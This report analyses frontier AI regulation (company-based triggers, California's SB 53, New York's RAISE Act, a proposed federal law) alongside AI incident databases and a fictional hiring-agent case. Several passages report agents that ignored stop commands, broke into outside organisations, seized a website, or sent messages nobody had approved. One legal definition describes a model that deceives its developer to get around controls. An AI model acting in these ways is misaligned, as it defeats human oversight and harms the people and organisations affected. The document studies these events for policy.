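Other AI rules could also use the responsible company as their main unit. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that laws on the most advanced AI apply to the companies that develop it, regardless of which models they train or what their customers do with them. They consider training compute too hard to count and consequential decisions too hard to define, whereas US law has regulated companies for centuries.

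### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. A bank that spent $2 billion on fraud detection would therefore fall outside the rule. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and a law could count only spending on computing. They think five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

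Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly compare banks with drug makers. US law regulates many financial firms as institutions, but it regulates medicines product by product. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, while a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They argue that frontier developers resemble banks in this respect.

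The comparison fits models that a developer runs on its own servers. When Anthropic left its biological-weapons classifiers off for eleven months in its exchanges with contractors, the risk came from the company's procedures, not from a change in its models. A model with published parameters is more like a medicine that has already shipped, because supervising the developer after release achieves much less.

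A spending test also avoids giving companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, as a test based on those capabilities would. And regulators would not need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because they could require each company to report at regular intervals on any new capabilities and tendencies it had found.

### Risks outside any one model

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several dangers that rules about models would not cover. A foreign government might steal a badly guarded training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that a company relies on for safety. A developer might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. The risk would then depend partly on the developer's other software, strategies and staff.

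Models can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some of it. An evaluator who tested them separately might pass both, even though the agent could get that knowledge from the weaker model.

Company-based and model-based rules differ less than this list suggests. The EU AI Act identifies providers by their models, but it also requires them to protect those models from theft. A law can use a model as its trigger and then impose duties on the whole company, an approach Ball and Ramakrishnan accept as a sensible intermediate step. Their argument is strongest for training methods, since a company can guard a model's parameters well and still let the method leak.

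### Coverage in California and New York

Two states have taken roughly this intermediate step. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, notes that California's SB 53 places duties on model developers instead of the businesses that deploy AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, some of the law's duties apply to all frontier developers and others only to large ones.

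New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as close to California's law in many respects. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Activity that counts | Size test for the fullest duties |
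|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | Research on broadly capable models | More than $1 billion a year spent on that research |
| SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue the year before |
| RAISE Act, first version | Training a frontier model | More than $100 million spent on computing to train such models |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue the year before |

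JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* explains that the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered some distilled models, those trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

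Revenue is a poor substitute for spending. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion, spends $2 billion on research and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but has sales of only $20 million. The laboratory would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test. Under the state laws it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so the most demanding duties would not apply until its sales grew enough, possibly well after its model became dangerous.

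Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but it also says that no current model reaches the law's compute threshold. The two statements can't both be right, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model that reaches the threshold.

New York and California require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, as published by Public.Law, requires the framework to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside standards. In California, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and a company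 that promises little is unlikely to incur it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier law and finds that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

The same legislative analysis says California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year starting in 2027 and recommend changes. These reviews make the threshold easier to keep current, though the legislature still has to act on the recommendations.

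### What the laws require on internal use

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains that large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another written schedule. This second duty does not depend on release, so it can cover an unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2.

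The state receives only a summary, without the underlying evidence, and the summary may arrive late. If a company starts using a model the day after sending one summary, the next may arrive three months later, after the model has written code and helped to train its successor. Because the summaries concern catastrophic risk, they would probably leave out an incident like the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

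### Congress and the Amodei proposal

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

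Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats take control of both houses in January and say that AI will be a priority, but President Trump could veto what they pass. For now, the state laws remain in force. The federal government has also acted without a statute. According to ARI, in June the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Such interventions can be quick, but a company cannot predict which of its models will be affected.

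On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined five elements for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These elements would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh explains in the newsletter post *AI* (2026).

| Proposed duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks and disclose serious incidents | Whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally |
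| Submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block the model | Before release, and also for internal training and use |
| Give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have | Continuously |
| Wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors | After developing such a model |
| Hold back training or deployment | When a model's capabilities pass a threshold without matching gains in safety and security |

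Coverage depends on the company, but most of the duties still concern particular models. Someone would have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one, which requires the kind of comparison between models that Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid. The exception is the embedded evaluators, whom Parekh compares to bank supervisors. People who work inside a company all year are better placed than a model tester to notice weak security or a neglected safety committee.

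Amodei's proposal would also start oversight before release. California asks for summaries of internal risk, whereas Amodei would let the government stop internal training or use. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but only of 14 days. Amodei argues that voluntary steps cannot be enough because a single company that doesn't take them could put the public at risk. Anthropic would gain if the law slowed its rivals, though it would slow Anthropic too. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic reception outside the company.

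### Spending and danger

A large budget does not make a company dangerous, and a company that spends $1.1 billion may well be more careful than one that spends $900 million. The Institute for Law & AI warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that rules built on several layers of proxies tend to become poorly matched to their purpose. A research budget is an even less direct proxy for risk than compute, since it includes salaries and failed experiments.

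Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply, as defenders of compute thresholds do, that the trigger is only a first filter. This is a good reply if dangerous models come only from the biggest spenders, but the progress of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, makes that doubtful.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index of general capability. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight flagships were also about two to six months behind at launch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar gap, about 4.4 months, based on the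 length of tasks that models can complete.

These figures compare public models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a closed model spends two months in internal use before its release, its developer's real lead over Kimi is about five months. Rules on internal use could give a government that extra time to prepare, but a quarterly report might arrive after more than half of the five months has passed.

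Some large companies, such as Amazon, lag the leading developers. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, so whether California's SB 53 covers it depends on how much compute it has used to train a model. Raschka's listing for Amazon's Ergo indicates that the model uses 55 billion parameters for each token. By the standard formula, and leaving aside reinforcement learning, Ergo would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unless Amazon has trained another model above that threshold, SB 53 may not apply to it, but the $1 billion test almost certainly would. In this case the $1 billion test, which is more purely company-based, works better than California's mixed test.

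Neither test helps much with Kimi. An American state would struggle to enforce reporting duties against a Chinese developer, and penalizing the developer could not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread to many developers, but maintain that it would still be necessary because the most advanced models would still pose some distinctive risks. For the other risks, they favour making critical infrastructure more resilient. They also consider restricting possession of powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that restrictions would work without close international coordination. A lead of three to five months is long enough to repair many software flaws before attackers get a comparable model, but probably too short to build new defences against biological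 weapons.

### Restructuring and downstream companies

A company might also try to avoid the trigger by reorganising, for example by dividing $1.5 billion of research among three subsidiaries, each spending $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law has dealt with this problem before. Banking regulators look for common control, labour law treats closely integrated businesses as one employer, and courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners. A sham division would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

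That reply covers companies with a common owner, but not independent companies that divide the work among themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's act excludes companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. The online shop is one of these, so it can remove its cap on refunds or connect the assistant to customers' bank details without coming under the act, even if the model's developer knows nothing about either change.

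Ball and Ramakrishnan leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and accept that some uses of AI may need their own laws. Their approach depends on those other laws staying in force. If Congress regulated frontier developers and overrode every state AI law in return, loan applicants in Colorado could lose their right to an explanation and get nothing in its place. ARI would therefore limit pre-emption to the functions that Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and leave other state laws and private lawsuits alone.

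## Counting incidents and harms

Compute thresholds, capability tests and lists of high-risk purposes are all ways to predict where harm will come from. Records of actual harm are a way to check those predictions. But these records use another unit, the incident, and the organisations that count incidents define it differently.

### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a nonprofit archive run by human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event with harm or near harm, then ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. Each incident gets one number, and later articles, lawsuits and official findings about it go under that number.

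The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related group as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (harm that could plausibly follow) or neither. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges it with any that match.

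| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Near misses | Count as incidents | Count as hazards, by definition |
| Warnings and studies with no specific event | Filed separately as "issues" | Often count as hazards, in the same total |
| A lawsuit months later | Joins the existing entry | May become a new entry, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days |
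| Size | Number 1618 in the batch to July 2026 | About 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026 |

The two totals differ about twelvefold, mostly because of these rules.

### How the totals change

Entries in incident databases vary widely in how much harm they cover. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) has one entry for more than 8,000 people whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and a separate entry for each of two Florida households that scammers targeted with AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has one entry for AI-enabled fraud in Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year, and another for a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before the victim lost any money. The total number of such entries is therefore a count of stories and a poor measure of harm.

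The monitor's count is also inflated because it does not always merge reports of the same event. On 4 December it had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, after fears that AI might break Bitcoin's cryptography. It also had a new entry for the EU's planned investigation of AI agents that had hacked outside organisations in the summer. The AIID treats an investigation of a known incident as a response to that incident, so it does not add to the total.

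The OECD's total grew by about 725 between 10 November and 5 December, or 29 a day. But according to the monitor's page, incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming safer, because the first depends on how much journalists write about AI harm and the second on how much they write about AI in general.

The AIID's growth depends on what its editors choose to research. They added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 37%. But at least 15 of the later entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated election videos there and searched past local press coverage. Without those 15, the increase would be 23%. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. Kosovo may have no more AI-generated political videos than countries whose press nobody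 searched.

Near misses are another source of disagreement. The AIID counts one only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power counts, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police could qualify because the spam filter that caught it belonged to the police. This rule excludes routine events, but it also discards evidence that a safety engineer would want about how often built-in safeguards were needed.

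By the OECD's definitions, the Taiwanese scam should be classed as a hazard because nobody lost money. The monitor's model labelled it an incident anyway, with the explanation that AI had played a direct role in the attempt. A researcher who wants to count only actual harm therefore has to read the entries rather than just filter by label.

### Six ways that AI causes harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for CSET, Hoffmann (2025) used the AIID to examine how harm happens. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already classified. Since those incidents were not randomly selected, Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200.

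| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | Forum users who cloned celebrities' voices for hateful messages |
| Attack on an AI system | Prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | An Arkansas program that miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries |
| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers who invalidated more than half of a set of English tests after software had flagged 97% of them as suspicious |
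| Integration harm | A Starbucks scheduling tool that worked as intended but left staff with unpredictable hours |

AI failure was the most common category, with 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because the reports did not show whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. The distinction matters for prevention because harm by design starts with a developer and misuse with a user.

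The categories help to test the other units. A better model might have calculated the Arkansas care hours correctly, but it would not have made the English-test reviewers more sceptical. The Starbucks tool did not malfunction, so a model evaluation would not have found the problem. An assessor would have needed to look at the deployment and ask the staff.

Hoffmann concludes from the large number of incidents involving narrow, single-purpose systems that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capability. The study does not measure each system's capability or calculate a correlation, so it does not establish how weak the relationship is. But the incidents give good reason to think that a law covering only the most advanced models would miss much of the harm on record. Narrow systems may account for an even larger share of incidents than the AIID shows, because the database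 relies on journalism, and dull failures of narrow software attract less coverage than shocking chatbot conversations.

The study can't show that narrow systems are individually as dangerous as advanced ones, because nobody knows how many of each are in use. If a million narrow systems caused 900 incidents a year and 10,000 highly capable ones caused 100, the narrow systems would account for 90% of the incidents, but each capable system would be about eleven times as likely to cause one. A regulator who wants to reduce the total should focus mainly on the narrow systems, while a company deciding whether to install a capable system should care about the risk per system.

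### Catastrophes that have not happened

Incident records are also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose that AI has had a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. The chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release would be 0.98⁴, or about 92%. A record with no catastrophes would therefore be likely, even though the expected harm is 20,000 deaths a year. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 2% would take about 148 years without a catastrophe.

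The record does count against very high estimates. If the chance had been 50% a year, four quiet years would have been only about 6% likely. But someone who expects the danger to come from future models can accept this and still worry, because the past four years are weak evidence about systems with abilities that earlier ones lacked.

Hoffmann's finding and the case for capability thresholds are therefore compatible. Most harm so far may have come from ordinary systems in badly chosen roles, while most of the expected harm in the coming years comes from a few advanced ones. Evidence for the second claim has to come from other sources, such as capability tests and laboratory experiments with novices, but incident records can still document precursors. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and does little damage, the incident still shows that one step towards a much worse event is possible.

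### Events that companies must report

Governments can require companies to report incidents, so they do not have to rely on newspapers. The EU AI Act calls a reportable event a "serious incident", while the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the term "critical safety incident".

| | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model, or by theft of or tampering with its parameters; harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage |
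| What counts without harm | Nothing | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers |

The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm, including harm that an AI system causes indirectly. In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance for high-risk systems only, on how to judge causation and when a provider counts as knowing about an incident. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Digital Omnibus had delayed the reporting duty along with the other high-risk rules. Models with systemic risk have a separate reporting template.

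California's definition mainly covers extreme events, and amendments made it narrower. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's parameters, the theft would not count under the relevant category until somebody was injured, although a report would be most useful before then. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law, so outside researchers cannot use that law to obtain them for a database.

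Many agent failures fall outside both definitions. In February 2026 the agent OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and carried on after commands to stop. This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it injured nobody and caused no serious property damage. The false police tip also falls outside both definitions. So does an agent that underpays millions of refunds by a few cents each, because no single loss is serious.

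Other cases are less clear. In May someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. The loss might count as serious harm to property in the EU, but it is far below California's billion-dollar threshold. Even in the EU, a trading bot is probably not a high-risk system, so any duty to report would fall on the provider of the underlying model. A leak of customers' bank details might count in the EU because it breaches data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but it would not count in California.

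There is also disagreement about whether the EU rules cover testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during security tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations and has asked whether the breaches affected anyone in the EU. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) say this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

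An exemption for research makes much less sense once an agent has broken into another company's computers than while the research stays in the laboratory, because the victim's loss is the same whether the agent was a commercial product or still being tested. OpenAI has already reported at least one earlier incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes a case in May in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. An EU spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received a report from the company.

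### Turning counts into rates

Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate expected harm, because it would leave out exposure. The AI Incident Database cites aviation, where deaths per passenger-mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The number of deaths alone would understate this improvement, because people fly much more now.

The same approach works for driverless cars because they record how far they travel. Waymo, for instance, publishes the distance its cars have driven with no human at the wheel, so researchers can compare its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers. Comparing incident counts without distances can be badly misleading. At least six entries in the AIID's May-to-July batch name Waymo, and at least two name its rival Zoox. If Waymo's six incidents came from 50 million miles of driving and Zoox's two from one million, the rates would be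 0.12 and 2 per million miles, and Zoox would have the worse record despite having fewer entries. A fair comparison would also have to match the roads, the weather and the severity of the crashes.

There is no agreed measure of chatbot use comparable to miles driven for cars. Incident rates could be calculated per user, per conversation or per hour, but companies publish too little data on any of these for outsiders to compare rates. The AI Incident Database (AIID) includes allegations that attackers in Florida, Finland and Israel consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Suppose 100 million adults use a chatbot, and five in every 100,000 adults kill someone in a given year. About 5,000 users would kill someone that year even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use the chatbot to find out whether it makes violence more likely. They would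 also need to know how often it talked someone out of an attack, which almost never makes the news.

Incident rates are even harder to estimate for agents. Atherton groups 11 of the 148 new AIID entries under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. That is about one entry per 900,000 tasks if companies ran ten million agent tasks in that period, or one per 90 million if they ran a billion. Both rates would be misleading, because the group includes incidents in which criminals deliberately used AI, and many companies never publicise their agents' mistakes.

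The most useful measure of exposure would be the number of agent runs, sorted by what the agent could do, such as send email, make payments or change a database. Developers already hold some of this data, as Anthropic showed when it searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins. They could publish these totals without revealing anything about individual customers. Until they do, researchers should follow Atherton and McGregor's advice not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates.

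### Hazards and harms in software security

As AI gets better at finding hazards such as software vulnerabilities, the recorded count can rise. Suppose researchers record 50,000 vulnerabilities one year and, with help from AI, 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1.4% of them in both years.

A recorded flaw is a hazard, and it causes harm only if someone exploits it. The AIID treats a vulnerability report as an issue unless an attacker uses the flaw or comes close to harming a real target. The number of recorded flaws can double without software becoming twice as dangerous, because most of those flaws existed before anyone found them, and developers can repair a flaw only after learning of it. If AI found every flaw in one year and developers fixed them all, software might be safer than ever despite the record number of hazards.

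The steady percentage is not entirely reassuring, though, because the number of exploited flaws in this example also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. Attackers may also later exploit some of the flaws recorded late in the year. The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure damage either, because one flaw may expose a single server and another millions of telephones. An insurer would want to know the losses and a software company would want to know how many flaws it has yet to fix, so they need separate figures.

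### Harm that builds up without an event

Some harms never produce an incident. Hoffmann leaves out how AI companions affect human relationships, how overreliance on AI affects education, and the effects of AI's energy use, because they rarely occur as separate events.

Employment shows how arbitrary the boundary can be. In November 2026 the OECD monitor recorded an incident when the airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts linked partly to AI, but it classed a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years as a hazard. If 20,000 companies each decided not to hire one graduate because AI could do the work, the loss would be more than 20 times as large as at Qantas. But nobody would be laid off, no company would make an announcement, and no graduate could identify the job they would have had. The monitor would have no entry for this loss unless someone wrote about the overall trend.

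The same monitor counted a survey as an incident because it found that employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come back. The AIID would normally file such a survey as an issue. The AIID's approach is more consistent, since a percentage is not an event, but it keeps the best evidence of a widespread harm out of the incident count. The harm to the graduates, like the harm to applicants whom every employer's shared model rejects, can be detected only by studying the whole population.

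Growing dependence can also make later events worse. Suppose a hospital's doctors rely on an AI system to read scans for five years without incident and gradually lose the skill themselves. If the system then fails for a week and patients die, an incident database will record the failure but not the loss of skill that made it deadly. An analyst who looked only at the incident might recommend a more reliable system, which would deepen the dependence.

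Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) generalises this pattern in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure systems, economic instability and loss of trust, which interact and weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related path in which governments and companies, which serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, could need them less as AI takes over more tasks.

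Both arguments describe a harm that a register of separate events would miss, but neither includes an estimate of how likely it is. They are also weak because almost any social problem can be described as contributing to a future collapse. Testing them requires measurable intermediate steps, such as a fall in junior hiring at companies that adopt AI compared with similar companies that do not, or a decline in how well doctors read scans unaided. Researchers have to take the first measurements before adoption, and the comparison becomes harder every year as fewer companies and hospitals remain without AI.

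## One hiring agent seen through each unit

In this fictional case, a staffing firm in 2028 recruits workers for companies in Colorado and Germany. Its engineers have built a hiring agent on an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agent can send email, manage a calendar and search the web. It screens 40,000 applicants a year, with one run for each, and decides whom the firm puts forward to its clients. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's law on automated decisions should both apply by 2028, although a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the Colorado law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

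The agent looks applicants up online and marks down anyone whose recent work it cannot find, so it wrongly rejects some qualified people returning from illness or parental leave. Suppose 4,000 applicants have a gap of more than a year in their work history, and half of them are qualified, the same share as among the other applicants. The agent rejects every unqualified applicant, but it also rejects 10% of qualified applicants without a gap and 30% of those with one. It therefore rejects 600 qualified people with gaps, 400 more than it would at the 10% rate.

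The agent also forwards one email to the wrong client, because two of the firm's clients have similar names. In the email, an applicant in Hamburg mentions her epilepsy when she asks for a morning interview. Suppose the agent makes a mistake like this about once in 40,000 runs.

### Which units catch the two failures

The table shows how each unit performs as current rules and company practice use it.

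| Unit | Whom it covers | Rejections: visible beforehand? | Rejections: recorded afterwards? | Email: visible beforehand? | Email: recorded afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | The firm | Doubtful | Partly, in required logs | Only if the firm thinks of it | Partly, in required logs |
| Training compute | The model's maker | No | No | No | No |
| Capability | The model's maker, if it runs tests | No | No | No | No |
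| Deployment | The firm | Possibly, from the web access | No | Yes, as a possibility | No |
| Decision | The firm | No | Yes, one applicant at a time | No | No |
| Run | The firm, if it keeps full logs | In trials, if testers compare groups | Only when someone adds up the runs | Very unlikely | Yes, in full |
| Developer | Probably neither company | No | No | No | No |
| Incident | The firm | Yes, from similar cases elsewhere | Only if someone notices the pattern | Yes, from similar cases elsewhere | Probably |

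The weak result for the AI system is surprising, because the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The firm built the agent and uses it, so it has the duties of both provider and deployer. But the Act's duty to look for bias applies to the data used to train, validate and test a system, and this agent's bias comes from web pages it finds while working. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that much of the data that shapes an agent may arrive only after release. The Act also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Private companies generally have this duty only if they provide public services or use AI to assess credit or certain insurance, so the staffing firm doesn't have it. The firm's accuracy tests could still reveal the problem if it ran them with web search on and compared people with and without gaps.

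Training compute matters here despite its four "No" cells. At 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model is general-purpose but below the systemic-risk threshold. Its maker would normally have to give companies that build on it documentation of what it can and cannot do. But Article 53(2) of the Act waives this duty for models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk. If this model's licence qualifies, the firm has no right to the documentation.

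Colorado's law gives rejected applicants in the state an explanation and a chance of human review. *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an official summary from the Colorado General Assembly, describes a developer that informs a deployer about the technology. In this case there may be no developer. Under the act, a company that builds a tool for internal purposes is not a developer unless it makes the tool available to someone else for consequential decisions. Nor is a component's maker a developer if another company builds the component into a covered tool without the maker's actual knowledge. The firm gives its clients a shortlist, not access to the agent, and the model's maker has never heard of the firm. The firm still owes applicants an explanation, but perhaps nobody has to document the agent's known limitations.

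Only the full logs contain a complete record of the email. Trial runs would almost certainly have missed it, since the chance of seeing such a mistake in 500 trials is about 1.2%. The same trials would include about 25 qualified applicants with gaps in their work history, and the agent would reject seven or eight of them instead of two or three. A tester would probably notice this if they sorted the results by work history, but might miss it if they sorted only by age and sex.

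Incident records are useful before the agent is built because other companies have already had similar failures. Gardhouse and colleagues mention a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it ranked CVs lower if they referred to women's activities. They also describe a startup's agent that in 2025 told an outsider about a confidential company acquisition, then sent an apology nobody had approved. The firm could have looked for both problems before it built anything. After the failures, data-protection law would probably bring the email into the official record. The GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, whatever software caused it. Nothing similar would bring the rejections into the record until somebody compared the groups.

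### How responsibility gets lost

The model provider knows what the model can do, the firm's engineers know the system, its recruiters see the decisions, and only the logs record what happened in a run. Gardhouse and colleagues explain how the AI Act depends on information passing between such groups. Model providers usually have the most expertise and money, but they cannot foresee every risk that arises when another company connects the model to its own tools. The company that builds the system knows the tools but relies on the model provider's assurances. Deployers know the setting best and have comparatively light duties.

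Each assessment also relies on an earlier one. A deployer assessing privacy risks may need facts about training data from the system's provider, who has to get them from the model's provider. The Act requires model providers to give others a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limitations. A provider might report strong results with a few general caveats, and its customers have few formal ways to demand more. Companies that supply an agent's outside tools, such as the email service here, may be neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, in which case what they share depends mostly on contracts.

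*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know about a risk that arose earlier in the supply chain. A supplier may keep the information confidential, or may not know that it created the risk. The risk may also come from a combination of several companies' work and appear only in use. The hiring agent's rejections fit the third reason. The model could judge experience from evidence and the search tool returned real pages, but together they penalised people who had been ill.

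Companies may also prefer not to look for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring creates evidence against the company that does it, while a company that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. If the staffing firm compared rejection rates every month, it would soon find the problem. The AI Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it poses a risk, so the firm might then have to stop using the agent, while a rival that never compared rates could keep using its own.

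Regulators have refused to let companies and agencies blame the software. A scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data-protection regulator dismissed that argument, according to Reed and colleagues. The staffing firm could expect the same response if it made that argument about its own rejections.

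Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but extend accountability to developers and integrators according to their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This seems fair for a rented model, whose developer can often see requests and change the model. This approach helps less here, because the developer of an open-weight model does not receive the firm's requests and cannot change the firm's copy.

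### A medical system under six regimes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* looks for gaps of this kind by applying six sets of rules and standards to its chest X-ray product, MedScan AI. In Indian health centres with no doctor on duty, the product books follow-ups and orders confirmatory tests for some low-risk patients without human approval.

The book divides the product's work into eight layers and scores each regime's coverage of each layer from 0 to 3. A 0 means no provision covers the layer, 1 means only indirect provisions or voluntary guidance do, 2 means a general duty does, and 3 means a specific, enforceable duty does. NIST is the US standards institute, whose AI frameworks are voluntary, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

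| Layer | EU AI Act | India | US federal and state | China | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Retrieval of patient records | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Output | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
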